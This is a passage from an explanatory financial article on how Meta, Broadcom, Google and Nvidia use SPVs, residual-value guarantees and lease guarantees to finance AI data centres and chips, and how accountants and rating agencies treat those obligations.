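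That flexibility is real, but Meta keeps most of the risk of a fall in the data centre's value and gives up most of the benefit of a rise. An outright owner that sold a $20 billion data centre for $12 billion would lose $8 billion, the same amount Meta pays in the invented example. If the data centre were worth $25 billion, an outright owner would keep the whole $5 billion gain, whereas Meta would have to share it with Blue Owl. Meta is also most likely to want to leave when demand for computing is weak, which is when data centres would probably be worth less.

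The structure has advantages over a simple loan. Meta can leave a valuable building without finding a buyer, for instance if it wants its computers elsewhere. Its guarantee also shrinks over time.

### The second deal, in El Paso

Within months, Meta was preparing to repeat the arrangement. In March 2026 it approved a plan to contribute $1.48 billion of data-centre assets to a venture with an outside partner. The assets were probably in El Paso, Texas. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported in May that Meta was seeking roughly $13 billion for a data centre there.

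The partner this time was BlackRock, which had bought Hyperion's bonds the year before. Meta (2026) announced the venture on 28 July. BlackRock owns the SPV, Sopaipilla Investor, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026), and its bonds also amortise.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% |
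| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion, due May 2049 | $12.5 billion, due November 2048 |
| Leases start | 2029 | 2028 |
| Lease terms | Four years, up to 20 in total | Four years, up to 20 in total |
| Guaranteed value at the start | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Guarantee lasts | 16 years | 16 years |
| Ratings | A+ from S&P | A+ from S&P; AA- from Fitch and KBRA |

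Meta again received cash at the start, and this time it said the payment was to bring BlackRock's stake to 80% and its own to 20%. Meta contributed assets worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock paid in $4.9 billion. After taking back about $1 billion, Meta had about $1.3 billion of the $6.2 billion total, or 21%, which matches its 20% stake allowing for rounding.

S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin called the deal almost a copy of the previous one, according to *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, 赵's account of a Financial Times story. Meta again covers construction costs above 105% of the budget. But 赵 writes that Meta can end the leases without penalty if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months. That could leave the bondholders with an unfinished data centre and no guarantee.

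The bondholders have no direct claim on the campus either. Sopaipilla borrows to invest in the venture, so its lenders can't simply seize the buildings if something goes wrong. S&P gave this as its reason for rating the bonds one notch below Meta, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026). Fitch and KBRA rated them AA-, the same as Meta. Only S&P had rated Hyperion's bonds, and the extra ratings may have made the new bonds easier for some investors to buy.

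The biggest change was the price. The initial guidance was a spread of about 2.875 percentage points over ten-year Treasuries, according to 金融界's *贝莱德发售123亿美元高评级债券 用于Meta得州数据中心* (2026). Hyperion's had been 2.25 points. Banks often start high and lower the spread as orders come in. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors were asking for about 0.4 points more than on Hyperion. An extra 0.4 points on $12.5 billion would add $50 million a year in interest at first. The bonds ended up with a higher interest rate than Hyperion's, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026).

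Hyperion's bonds had meanwhile fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 7% on the simple repayment schedule. Early discussions of the El Paso bonds started at a yield just above 7%. Investors who could buy either would want a similar return.

Meta's ordinary bonds had also become less popular with investors. Their average spread had widened by 44.6 basis points over the previous year, according to The DESK, about the same as the extra 0.4 percentage points that investors were asking for in El Paso. The comparison is rough, because the average can shift when a company sells more long-term bonds. Still, most of the El Paso increase seems to have come from Meta's growing debts and the general supply of AI bonds, and little from the SPV or the guarantee.

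Meta didn't move all its projects into ventures. In July it announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts, at a total cost of more than $50 billion, and Quartz (2026) reported that Meta alone would own the additional part. Li said Meta still paid for its plans mainly with cash from the business.

Meta also kept borrowing in its own name. It sold $30 billion of bonds two weeks after Beignet's sale in October 2025, and another $15 billion in early November 2026, according to *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), a Reuters report. The November sale followed Meta's third-quarter results, as JPMorgan had expected. Brill's figure of $25 billion for Meta's bonds in 2026 evidently doesn't include that sale, so the total for the year was probably about $40 billion.

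## How chipmakers guarantee loans for AI chips

Meta's guarantees cover data centres that it plans to use itself, whereas Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, which all develop AI chips, have guaranteed payments that other companies owe. The best-documented case is Project Big Sky, a private deal from June 2026 in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, will rent. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on most of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

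The chips are TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google and Broadcom develop together. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Its revenue was growing very fast, but its record was much shorter than Broadcom's and gave lenders little evidence of how it would cope with a bad year.

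### How Project Big Sky works

The name Big Sky was internal to the deal, as The Paypers reported. The money and the chips move as follows.

1. Atlas SP Partners, a unit of the investment firm Apollo, set up an SPV to own the chips.
2. Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, together with the investment firm Blackstone and several banks. Other investors took about half of the debt, according to Quartz (2026).
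3. The SPV buys racks, which are cabinets of connected chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers whatever the protected lenders are still owed, up to a limit.

Epoch AI describes the lenders paying out the loan in about 16 instalments, timed to the arrival of the racks, with around $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027. Apollo's law firm, Latham & Watkins, called this a multi-year schedule in *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026). Because of the instalments, the SPV never owes much more than it has spent on racks, so the lenders have racks to sell if the deal fails early.

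Broadcom said in its quarterly report that its exposure grows as racks arrive, shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, and could reach at most $29 billion. That maximum is lower than the $30 billion of debt it protects, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the early instalments before the lenders pay out the last ones. Since the exposure builds gradually, Broadcom was guaranteeing far less than $29 billion in August 2026, when bond investors were worrying about it.

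The rent is large for a company of Anthropic's age. Rent that repays $34.5 billion in equal annual payments over five years, at an average interest rate of 6%, would be about $8.2 billion a year, before any profit for the SPV's owners. That is nearly all of Anthropic's annual revenue at the end of 2025, but about a sixth of its revenue by May 2026, which was running at more than $47 billion a year.

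### Which lenders Broadcom protects

The debt has three parts, or tranches, which differ in who gets repaid first and who can call on Broadcom.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Investors bought the A2 and B notes at face value, so they yield 5.75% and 8.5%.

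Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the SPV still owes $18 billion to the senior lenders and $4.5 billion to the junior ones. These amounts are invented and exclude interest and costs. The outcome depends on what the racks sell for.

| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays them | Junior lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $18 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
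| $20 billion | $18 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion | Nothing |

Broadcom's payment follows the same rule as Meta's. The junior lenders lose money before Broadcom does, and in the second row they lose more than half of what they lent while Broadcom pays nothing.

Broadcom can take over the lease instead of selling the racks in a weak market. It would then have to pay the rent itself and find another customer who wants TPUs. This could be cheaper than selling if prices for used chips are only temporarily low.

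Press accounts of the guarantee differ. The Paypers wrote that Broadcom would cover interest payments, while Quartz wrote that it would cover the full balance owed to holders of A1 and A2 notes. Broadcom describes the guarantee as covering Anthropic's lease obligations, which is much closer to Quartz's version because the rent repays the principal as well as the interest.

The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the guarantee's value to investors, because A2 lenders also get repaid before B lenders and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. However, investors bought only $4.5 billion of unprotected notes. If Apollo had tried to sell $34.5 billion of unprotected notes, investors might have wanted more than 8.5% or refused altogether. The guarantee's main effect may have been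 to increase how much the SPV could borrow.

Even the protected lenders earn more than they would by lending to Broadcom directly. Broadcom sold five-year bonds in January 2026 with a 4.3% coupon, almost 1.5 percentage points less than the A2 notes pay. Changes in interest rates by June probably explain little of that gap, since Nvidia sold five-year bonds at 4.5% that month. The A2 notes are private and harder to sell, and lenders have a claim on Broadcom only after a default and a sale, so they would want some extra yield even if they were sure Broadcom would pay.

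### Broadcom's plans for more deals

Big Sky was the first transaction on the AI XPV Platform, which Broadcom launched on 9 June with Apollo and Blackstone as its first main investors (Broadcom, 2026). The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by electrical power, by the end of 2028 for AI laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI. Big Sky pays for a little more than one gigawatt.

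Bank of America estimated that the platform could carry about $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029 if it reached 20 gigawatts. A rough calculation from Big Sky gives a similar answer. At $30 billion of senior debt per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require $600 billion in total. If the racks arrive at an even pace from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, the average rack will have been in use for 1.75 years by mid-2029. If the debt on each rack falls evenly to zero over five years, 35% of it will be gone by then:

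$30 billion × 20 × (1 − 1.75/5) = $390 billion

The bank may have calculated the estimate differently, but the estimate assumes the platform will meet its target, which is about 20 times the size of the first deal.

It is also an estimate of the platform's debt, and Broadcom's share of the risk would depend on future contracts. If Broadcom protected all the senior lenders, as it did in Big Sky, it would be guaranteeing more than five times its own debt, which was $66.7 billion in May 2026. A guarantee that large would be hard to reconcile with a strong credit rating. Epoch AI expects later deals to be cheaper to finance once lenders have seen Anthropic pay its rent for a while, and they may then accept a smaller guarantee or none.

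### Google's guarantees for the buildings

Anthropic also needs data centres for the TPUs. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent five for it, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Separate project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

The clearest example is developer TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site. The project borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. TeraWulf has to finish the buildings, and its tenant, Fluidstack, starts paying rent on each one when it is ready, under a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt.

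These lenders earn 2 percentage points more than the A2 lenders in Big Sky, even though Google is at least as strong a company as Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests they want compensation for possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Google's guarantee of each lease takes effect only when that lease begins, so it doesn't protect them during construction.

### What Nvidia promised in its $500 billion plan

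Nvidia has far more customers than Broadcom, and its plan of 10 August was correspondingly broad. It reached preliminary agreements, in the form of memorandums of understanding, with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that he had approached only those six firms and that none had turned him down (Gillespie, 2026).

The computing equipment would serve as collateral, so lenders could take it if the borrower defaulted. Nvidia wouldn't choose the projects. The six firms are supposed to judge for themselves whether a customer can pay and what the chips will be worth later.

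Press reports differed on how much of the risk Nvidia would keep. Nvidia wrote in a blog post that it might "in some cases" support the residual value of "up to 25% of an opportunity", and that it would decide project by project. The 25% is therefore a ceiling for each project, not a promise to guarantee a quarter of the whole $500 billion.

If it gave the maximum support to every project in a $500 billion programme, its exposure would be $125 billion. The real figure should be lower, because some projects will get less support or none and customers will pay down their debts over time. The maximum would rise if the platforms raised more than $500 billion.

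The post leaves open whether Nvidia would bear the first losses. Suppose investors are still owed $100 million when a customer defaults, and Nvidia's support is worth up to $25 million. The contract could work in at least three ways:

- Nvidia covers the first $25 million of losses.
- Nvidia covers a quarter of every loss, alongside the investors.
- Nvidia promises that the chips will be worth at least $25 million, and pays only if they sell for less.

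| Chips sell for | Nvidia pays if it covers first losses | Nvidia pays if it shares every loss | Nvidia pays if it guarantees a minimum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| $40 million | $25 million | $15 million | Nothing |
| $10 million | $25 million | $22.5 million | $15 million |

Nvidia can't lose more than $25 million under any of these versions, but in an ordinary downturn, when chips fall only moderately in value, a first-loss guarantee protects investors almost completely, while a guaranteed minimum does nothing for them. Nvidia's phrase "residual value" would fit the third version well, but it could describe the others too, and the terms may vary between projects. Fortune (2026) noted two days after the announcement that the details of the arrangements were still unknown.

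Nvidia presented the plan as an answer to critics who accuse it of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its customers' purchases of its products. Bringing in outside investors helps, since most of the money at risk would be theirs. But a first-loss guarantee would give them less reason to be careful, because they could approve a fairly poor project and expect Nvidia to absorb the likely losses. They would have much more at stake if Nvidia guaranteed only a low minimum value.

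Nvidia also argued that its 25% limit was well below the support in other chip financings. The comparison is fair, since Broadcom protects 87% of the debt in Big Sky. Nvidia says it can offer less support because many companies can use its chips, which should make them easier for lenders to sell or rent out again. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) agreed that older Nvidia chips had shown some value as collateral, but warned that the plan depends on demand for computing staying strong.

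### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio

In the same month, Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion to support a data-centre campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio. The guarantee is almost as large as the upper limit of Nvidia's whole financing plan. An affiliate of OpenAI will rent the site, which is to have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity.

This guarantee covers part of the rent and power payments, and has nothing to do with the resale value of chips. The 25% limit doesn't apply to it. According to the quarterly report of Nvidia, it works like this:

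- SB Energy builds the campus in nine phases. The guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first phase to be complete in its 2029 financial year, which is roughly calendar 2028.
- Nvidia has to pay after certain defaults by the tenant.
- The amount guaranteed for each phase should fall over its 20-year lease.
- The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.
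- The site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site, which would add roughly $94 billion at the same rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt.

Nvidia's guarantees total $108.5 billion, according to the report. The remaining $3.5 billion covers rent that several smaller cloud companies owe for data centres. Those companies have set aside $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party. That money would absorb some of the loss if they defaulted.

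By November the total had risen to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio guarantee still accounted for $105 billion of it, so the others must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. Colette Kress, the finance chief who had become interim chief executive, said Nvidia would be selective about further support.

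Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Investors can learn very little from this about the Ohio site, because no lease there was due to begin until about 2028. Nvidia could probably afford a large payment. Its net profit was $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, so $118 billion is less than two quarters' profit at that rate. But its profits might be much lower by the time a guarantee came due.

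Some of Nvidia's other commitments have a similar effect to guarantees. At the end of July it had agreed to pay cloud companies up to $36 billion for computing capacity. The cloud companies buy Nvidia's equipment and can rent the capacity to other customers who offer a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. If they can't find other customers, Nvidia has to pay but can use the capacity for its own research. Nvidia had also signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expected to pass on to other companies. None of this $56 billion is in the $108.5 billion total.

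### Which plans had become signed deals

The guarantors had signed binding contracts for several of these arrangements by December 2026, including the two largest guarantees. Broadcom's and Nvidia's bigger financing programmes were much less certain.

| Arrangement | Most the guarantor could pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Project Big Sky (Broadcom) | $29 billion | Signed on 8 June; lenders pay in instalments |
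| Rest of Broadcom's platform | Depends on later contracts | A target of more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 |
| Five data centres for Anthropic (Google) | Part of the losses on $15.2 billion of debt | Project companies had borrowed the money by August |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus (Nvidia) | $105 billion | Signed in August; takes effect in phases from about 2028 |
| Nvidia's other guarantees | About $13 billion | In Nvidia's total for October |
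| Nvidia's plan with six financial firms | $125 billion if Nvidia gave full support to $500 billion of projects | Memorandums signed in August |

In its late-August results, Nvidia still described the plan with the six firms as subject to definitive agreements. Its guarantees rose by $9.5 billion over the next quarter. Even if the whole increase had come from the plan, it would have supported only $38 billion of projects at the full 25%, less than a tenth of the target.

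In late May, before Big Sky was signed, The Next Web (2026) described it as a deal of about $36 billion with roughly $31 billion of protected debt. Both amounts were about $1 billion lower in the final deal. Nvidia's preliminary agreement with six separate firms could still change much more.

### Why chipmakers take the risk

A guarantee lets a chipmaker sell to customers who couldn't otherwise borrow enough, and it requires no cash upfront. Broadcom's business generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to 3 May. If Broadcom had lent the SPV $30 billion itself, it would have used up nearly nine months of cash at that rate. By guaranteeing the debt instead, it kept that cash and the SPV could still buy the racks.

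Chipmakers also place their own orders long before customers pay. In May, Broadcom had firm commitments to buy $128 billion of goods and services, mostly parts and other inventory, over the next few years. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. Both companies would be in trouble if their customers couldn't finance the chips they wanted.

Chipmakers' high profit margins make the risk easier to accept. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products. If a project costs $100 million and $60 million of that goes on Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $45 million. If it has guaranteed 25% of the project and has to pay in full, it still has $20 million left, before research, other overheads and tax. The guarantee is worth giving only if the customer couldn't have bought the equipment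 without it, because otherwise Nvidia would have made the same sale without the risk.

By the same reasoning, Broadcom is more exposed. Its gross margin was 69% in the quarter to May. Even if all $34.5 billion of the Big Sky debt were spent on Broadcom's products at that margin, its gross profit would be about $24 billion, less than the $29 billion it could owe. The margin on complete racks may well be lower, since they contain other companies' parts. Broadcom would have to pay the full amount only if Anthropic defaulted at the peak and the racks were worthless, which is very unlikely. But Broadcom could lose more on this deal than it earned, which is much less likely for Nvidia because of its 25% limit.

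Guarantors can ask for other benefits in return. Nvidia got a nearly exclusive site in Ohio, which should keep rival chips out while the agreement lasts. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, so it could also gain if the developer does well.

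## How accountants and rating agencies treat the guarantees

Investors can lend tens of billions of dollars on the strength of a guarantee that adds almost nothing to the guarantor's recorded debt. US accounting rules allow this because they apply several separate tests, and a company can pass all of them while carrying most of the risk. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules in numbered topics, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces them for listed companies. Rating agencies start from the accounts and make their own adjustments.

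### When a company must consolidate an SPV

To consolidate another entity is to add its assets and debts to your own balance sheet, as if the two were one company. Normally a company consolidates whatever it owns a majority of. That works badly for SPVs, whose legal owners may have little money at risk and few decisions to make. Topic 810 therefore has a special test for what it calls variable interest entities. A company must consolidate one if it meets both of these conditions:

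- It has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or can receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

The Hyperion venture in Louisiana is a variable interest entity. Meta clearly meets the condition about losses because it guarantees the campus's value, so it must put the venture on its balance sheet if it also has power over the venture's most important decisions. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta argued that those decisions are about remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It concluded that it doesn't have power over them and left the venture off its balance sheet.

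This argument has some merit. While Meta stays, the leases fix most of what happens and leave the owners little to decide. The main uncertainty is what the campus will earn without Meta. But Meta manages the construction and the property, and the campus will need to be remarketed only if Meta chooses to leave.

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, marked the decision not to consolidate the data center project as a key matter in its audit of the 2025 accounts. US auditors of large listed companies must identify the matters that required their hardest judgments, and doing so doesn't change their opinion of the accounts. Ernst & Young evidently found the question difficult, but Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) went too far in describing the auditor's step as a rare warning.

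Consolidating the venture might also change less than critics expect, because Beignet, rather than the venture, sold the bonds. If Meta consolidated only the venture, it would add the campus to its assets and probably show the 80% it doesn't own as outside owners' equity. The bonds would appear as Meta's debt only if Meta also had to consolidate Beignet.

### How leases and guarantees reach the balance sheet

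Under Topic 842, a tenant records a lease on the day the owner makes the building available for use. It records a liability equal to the present value of the remaining rent, and an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. Before that day the owner hasn't delivered anything, so the tenant accounts for the lease much like an order for goods that haven't arrived. But a tenant that controls the building during construction must record it as its own.

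Tenants have to describe significant leases of this kind in the notes to their accounts. Meta had $182.88 billion of them at the end of March 2026, more than three times its long-term debt, and some won't start until 2036. Oracle had committed more than $100 billion to lease data-centre buildings for the Stargate project with OpenAI and SoftBank, and Advisor Perspectives noted in late 2025 that these leases were only starting to appear in Oracle's accounts.

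Two further rules limit the liability once a lease begins. The tenant counts rent for a renewal period only if it is reasonably certain to renew, which is a high bar. And if the tenant has guaranteed the building's value, it counts only the amount it will probably owe under the guarantee:

liability = present value of the committed rent + present value of the probable guarantee payment

"Probable" means likely to happen. A tenant that sees a one-in-four chance of paying $4 billion therefore adds nothing to its liabilities for the guarantee, although the average cost is $1 billion.

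Meta recorded a liability for a probable loss after a New Mexico judge fined it $25 billion in October 2026, even though it planned to appeal, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). Meta hasn't disclosed the size of the liability. By contrast, it recorded nothing for its Hyperion guarantee in the first quarter.

Chipmakers face a stricter rule because they guarantee someone else's obligations. Topic 460 requires them to record the fair value of the guarantee as a liability on the first day, even if they will probably never have to pay. A tenant's guarantee of the value of the building it rents falls under the lease rules instead.

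Suppose a chipmaker sells $1 billion of chips to an SPV and guarantees up to $250 million of the lenders' losses. An independent guarantor would have charged $10 million for the same guarantee. The chipmaker records a $10 million liability and normally treats $10 million of the sale price as a guarantee fee, which it records as income gradually as the risk declines. If the guarantee covers a customer's failure to pay, the chipmaker generally also records an allowance for expected losses, which would be $2 million for a 2% chance of paying $100 million. It must disclose the full $250 million in the notes to its financial statements.

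The recorded amount can thus be accurate on average and still be tiny next to the worst case. In Broadcom's Project Big Sky, the unprotected notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than most of the protected ones. If the $30 billion of protected debt falls in five equal yearly steps, that gap adds up to about $2.5 billion:

2.75% × ($30 billion + $24 billion + $18 billion + $12 billion + $6 billion) ≈ $2.5 billion

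This is a rough guide to the value of a promise that could cost Broadcom up to $29 billion.

### One data centre, financed twice

A hypothetical company needs a $10 billion data centre. It can sell $10 billion of its own 20-year bonds at 5%, or an SPV can borrow the same amount at 6.5%, build the data centre and lease it to the company.

The lease runs for four years at $1 billion a year, paid at the end of each year, and the company can renew it four times. The company also guarantees that the building will be worth $9 billion if the company leaves after the first term. The SPV will still owe its lenders about $8.5 billion at that point, so the lenders are relying on the company whether it renews the lease or leaves. The company owns no part of the SPV and doesn't control it.

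On the day the building opens, the company records four years of rent, discounted at its own borrowing rate of 5%:

1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴ ≈ $3.55 billion

| | Own bonds | Lease from the SPV |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet during construction | Building costs so far; bonds sold so far | Nothing |
| Notes during construction | Interest rate and repayment dates | A $4 billion lease that hasn't started; a guarantee of up to $9 billion |
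| Balance sheet on opening day | $10 billion building; $10 billion of bonds | $3.55 billion right to use the building; $3.55 billion lease liability |
| Balance sheet after two years | Building, less depreciation; $10 billion of bonds | $1.86 billion lease liability and a smaller right to use the building |
| Notes after opening | Interest rate and repayment dates | Rent due each year; the guarantee |

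The lease liability falls to zero by the end of the fourth year. If the company then renews at the same rent, the liability returns to $3.55 billion and starts falling again. The company could occupy the building for 20 years and pay $20 billion of rent without its recorded liability ever exceeding $3.55 billion.

Suppose demand for computing collapses after two years, so the company expects to leave at the end of the term, when it thinks the building will be worth $6 billion. A $3 billion guarantee payment is now probable. Adding its present value of $2.72 billion raises the recorded liability from $1.86 billion to $4.58 billion, at a time when the company is probably already doing badly. If the company had issued its own bonds instead, its debt would not jump, because it would have carried the full $10 billion all along, but it would have had to write down the building.

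Accounting rules can allow a company to leave both later rent and a guarantee off its balance sheet, even when it will probably have to pay one of them. A company might see a 60% chance of renewing its lease, a 20% chance of leaving and owing money on the guarantee, and a 20% chance of leaving and owing nothing because the building has kept its value. It leaves out the later rent because it isn't reasonably certain to renew, and it leaves out the guarantee because it probably won't owe anything on it. Yet there is an 80% chance that it will have to pay one or the other, so the balance sheet is a poor guide to what the company will spend.

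### What Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia disclose

Meta discloses a good deal about Hyperion, including why it does not consolidate the venture and the most it could lose. But the guarantee is in a note about investments in private companies, while Meta's purchase contracts and its leases that have not yet begun are three notes later, under commitments. A reader who checked only the commitments note could miss the guarantee.

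The note also omits details an investor would need to value the guarantee. Meta wrote that the guaranteed value "decreases over time" but gave no schedule, and it mentioned "certain other conditions" for a payment without listing them. Meta was no more specific when it announced the El Paso venture.

In July, an analyst asked Meta how to think about these off-balance-sheet obligations. Susan Li replied that the value of the backstop falls over time and referred him to the quarterly report for more detail, according to Meta's transcript. Readers couldn't work out from the first-quarter note what Meta might owe in 2033, when the first Hyperion leases run out. Some people outside Meta have evidently seen the schedule of guaranteed values, since Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan was able to compare the guaranteed value with the remaining debt on each date.

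Purchase contracts are much bigger than the guarantees. Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments at the end of March, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centres. Rijo reported a figure of $454.52 billion in the third-quarter filing. Meta had also agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity if the provider couldn't sell it to others, an arrangement much like Nvidia's commitments to cloud companies.

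Broadcom disclosed more about timing, describing how the exposure will rise and fall over the life of the deal. According to 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026), Broadcom also disclosed that an investment partner had taken over purchases of racks containing its custom AI chips. The buyer of the racks is therefore no longer the company that will use them, which matters when analyzing Broadcom's sales.

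Nvidia also explains when its guarantees take effect and when they can end early. The maximum it could owe under them is easy to find, but most of that amount relates to Ohio leases that haven't begun, so it is a poor guide to what Nvidia could have to pay next year.

### What rating agencies count as debt

Rating agencies adjust companies' accounts to compare those that own their buildings with those that rent. S&P and Moody's normally add lease liabilities to debt, while Fitch generally treats rent as a running cost and deducts it from earnings. Both methods make a tenant look weaker. Agencies have more discretion over guarantees, and can add some or all of the guaranteed amount to debt, depending on how likely they think it is that the guarantor will have to pay. Al Bayan reported in August that they count some of the AI guarantees as debt-like obligations.

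The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the invented company has $20 billion of other debt and $20 billion of annual EBITDA, and the building has just opened.

| What counts as debt | Debt | Debt divided by EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Own bonds | $30.0 billion | 1.50 |
| Lease liability only | $23.5 billion | 1.18 |
| Lease liability and the full guarantee, discounted | $31.0 billion | 1.55 |

With the full guarantee included, the leased building adds slightly more debt than the bonds would have, because the SPV borrows at a higher rate and the company guarantees a little more than the SPV will owe. Counting the full guarantee assumes the building will be worthless, which is harsh, but a company's own bonds also count in full whatever the building is worth. An agency that wants to treat the two arrangements alike has a good reason to count most of the guarantee.

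Rating agencies also consider leases that tenants have not yet recorded. Moody's described leases on data centres still under construction as equivalent to debt, according to Ma (2026) in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*. Even so, it thought hyperscalers had some of the strongest balance sheets of any companies and saw no imminent risk to their investment-grade ratings.

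By September Moody's was more worried about how fast commitments were growing each quarter, and its analysts wrote that this pace deserved attention as well as the total, 杨 reported in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. Guarantees were only about 5% of the commitments Moody's counted, most of which were leases and purchase contracts.

S&P compares each company's projected debt-like commitments with its EBITDA, and sets a limit above which it may lower the rating. The limit depends on the business and on the current rating, since a company rated AAA has to keep much lower debt than one rated BBB. S&P's forecasts assume that the AI investments will work out. The agency can't verify this because hyperscalers don't tell its analysts what return they earn on AI, although the analysts see a lot of other private information. Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with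 hyperscalers?*, found the assumption reasonable but thought S&P's tone had changed. If AI earns less than expected, EBITDA will be lower just when guarantee payments become more likely, and both will worsen the ratio.

Even S&P may be missing some obligations. Mark Habib, its head of digital infrastructure, told a roundtable on 19 October that hyperscalers may carry more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). He was concerned about financing tied to data centres and smaller AI companies. A follow-up, EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026), clarified that S&P hadn't estimated how much it might be missing. His remarks are a reason to treat S&P's ratios as uncertain, but they don't show that the missing amount is large.

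### Why an SPV's bonds can have almost the guarantor's rating

An SPV with a single half-built campus and very little equity would get a poor rating on its own. S&P gave Beignet an A+ because its bondholders should lose money only if Meta can't pay or if a loss arises that the contracts don't cover.

Because of those gaps, the bonds can be rated a little lower than the guarantor. Suppose Meta has a 1% chance of defaulting over some period, and bondholders face a further 0.2% chance of losing money while Meta is still solvent, perhaps because of a dispute over the campus's value. The bonds are then slightly riskier than Meta's own debt. S&P took off one notch in both deals, and Fitch, which rated only the El Paso bonds, took off none.

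S&P can rely on Meta's promise and Meta's accountants can record nothing for it without contradiction, because S&P is judging whether Meta would pay if it had to, while the accountants are judging whether it will probably have to. But an agency would be inconsistent if it used the promise to raise the SPV's rating and then ignored it when rating Meta.

Advisor Perspectives reported that Meta approached Moody's and S&P before closing the Hyperion deal to make sure the structure wouldn't hurt its investment-grade rating. Meta was rated AA-, six notches above the bottom of investment grade, so it was more likely protecting that rating than worrying about losing investment grade.

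Companies often pay rating agencies for such opinions. They also pay the agencies to rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to be accommodating. But if Meta asked the agencies about the deal first, it can hardly have been hiding it from them.

### Whether the debt is hidden

*Closing A New Accounting Loophole Residual Value Guarantees* (New Constructs, 2026) argues that a payment under Meta's guarantee would be a real liability and that Meta is using the rules to hide billions of dollars. FASB published the rule in 2016, and large companies had to apply it from 2019. The same standard brought most ordinary leases onto the balance sheet for the first time, so FASB probably wasn't trying to help companies hide debt.

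Moody's found that the five hyperscalers were following US accounting standards, and noted that not all the commitments would turn into cash payments, as 杨 reported. This supports the usual defense that the arrangements are legal. The other usual defense is that companies disclose them, and the notes do give the largest amount each company might pay. But Meta's notes don't give outsiders enough information to estimate what it would owe on a given date.

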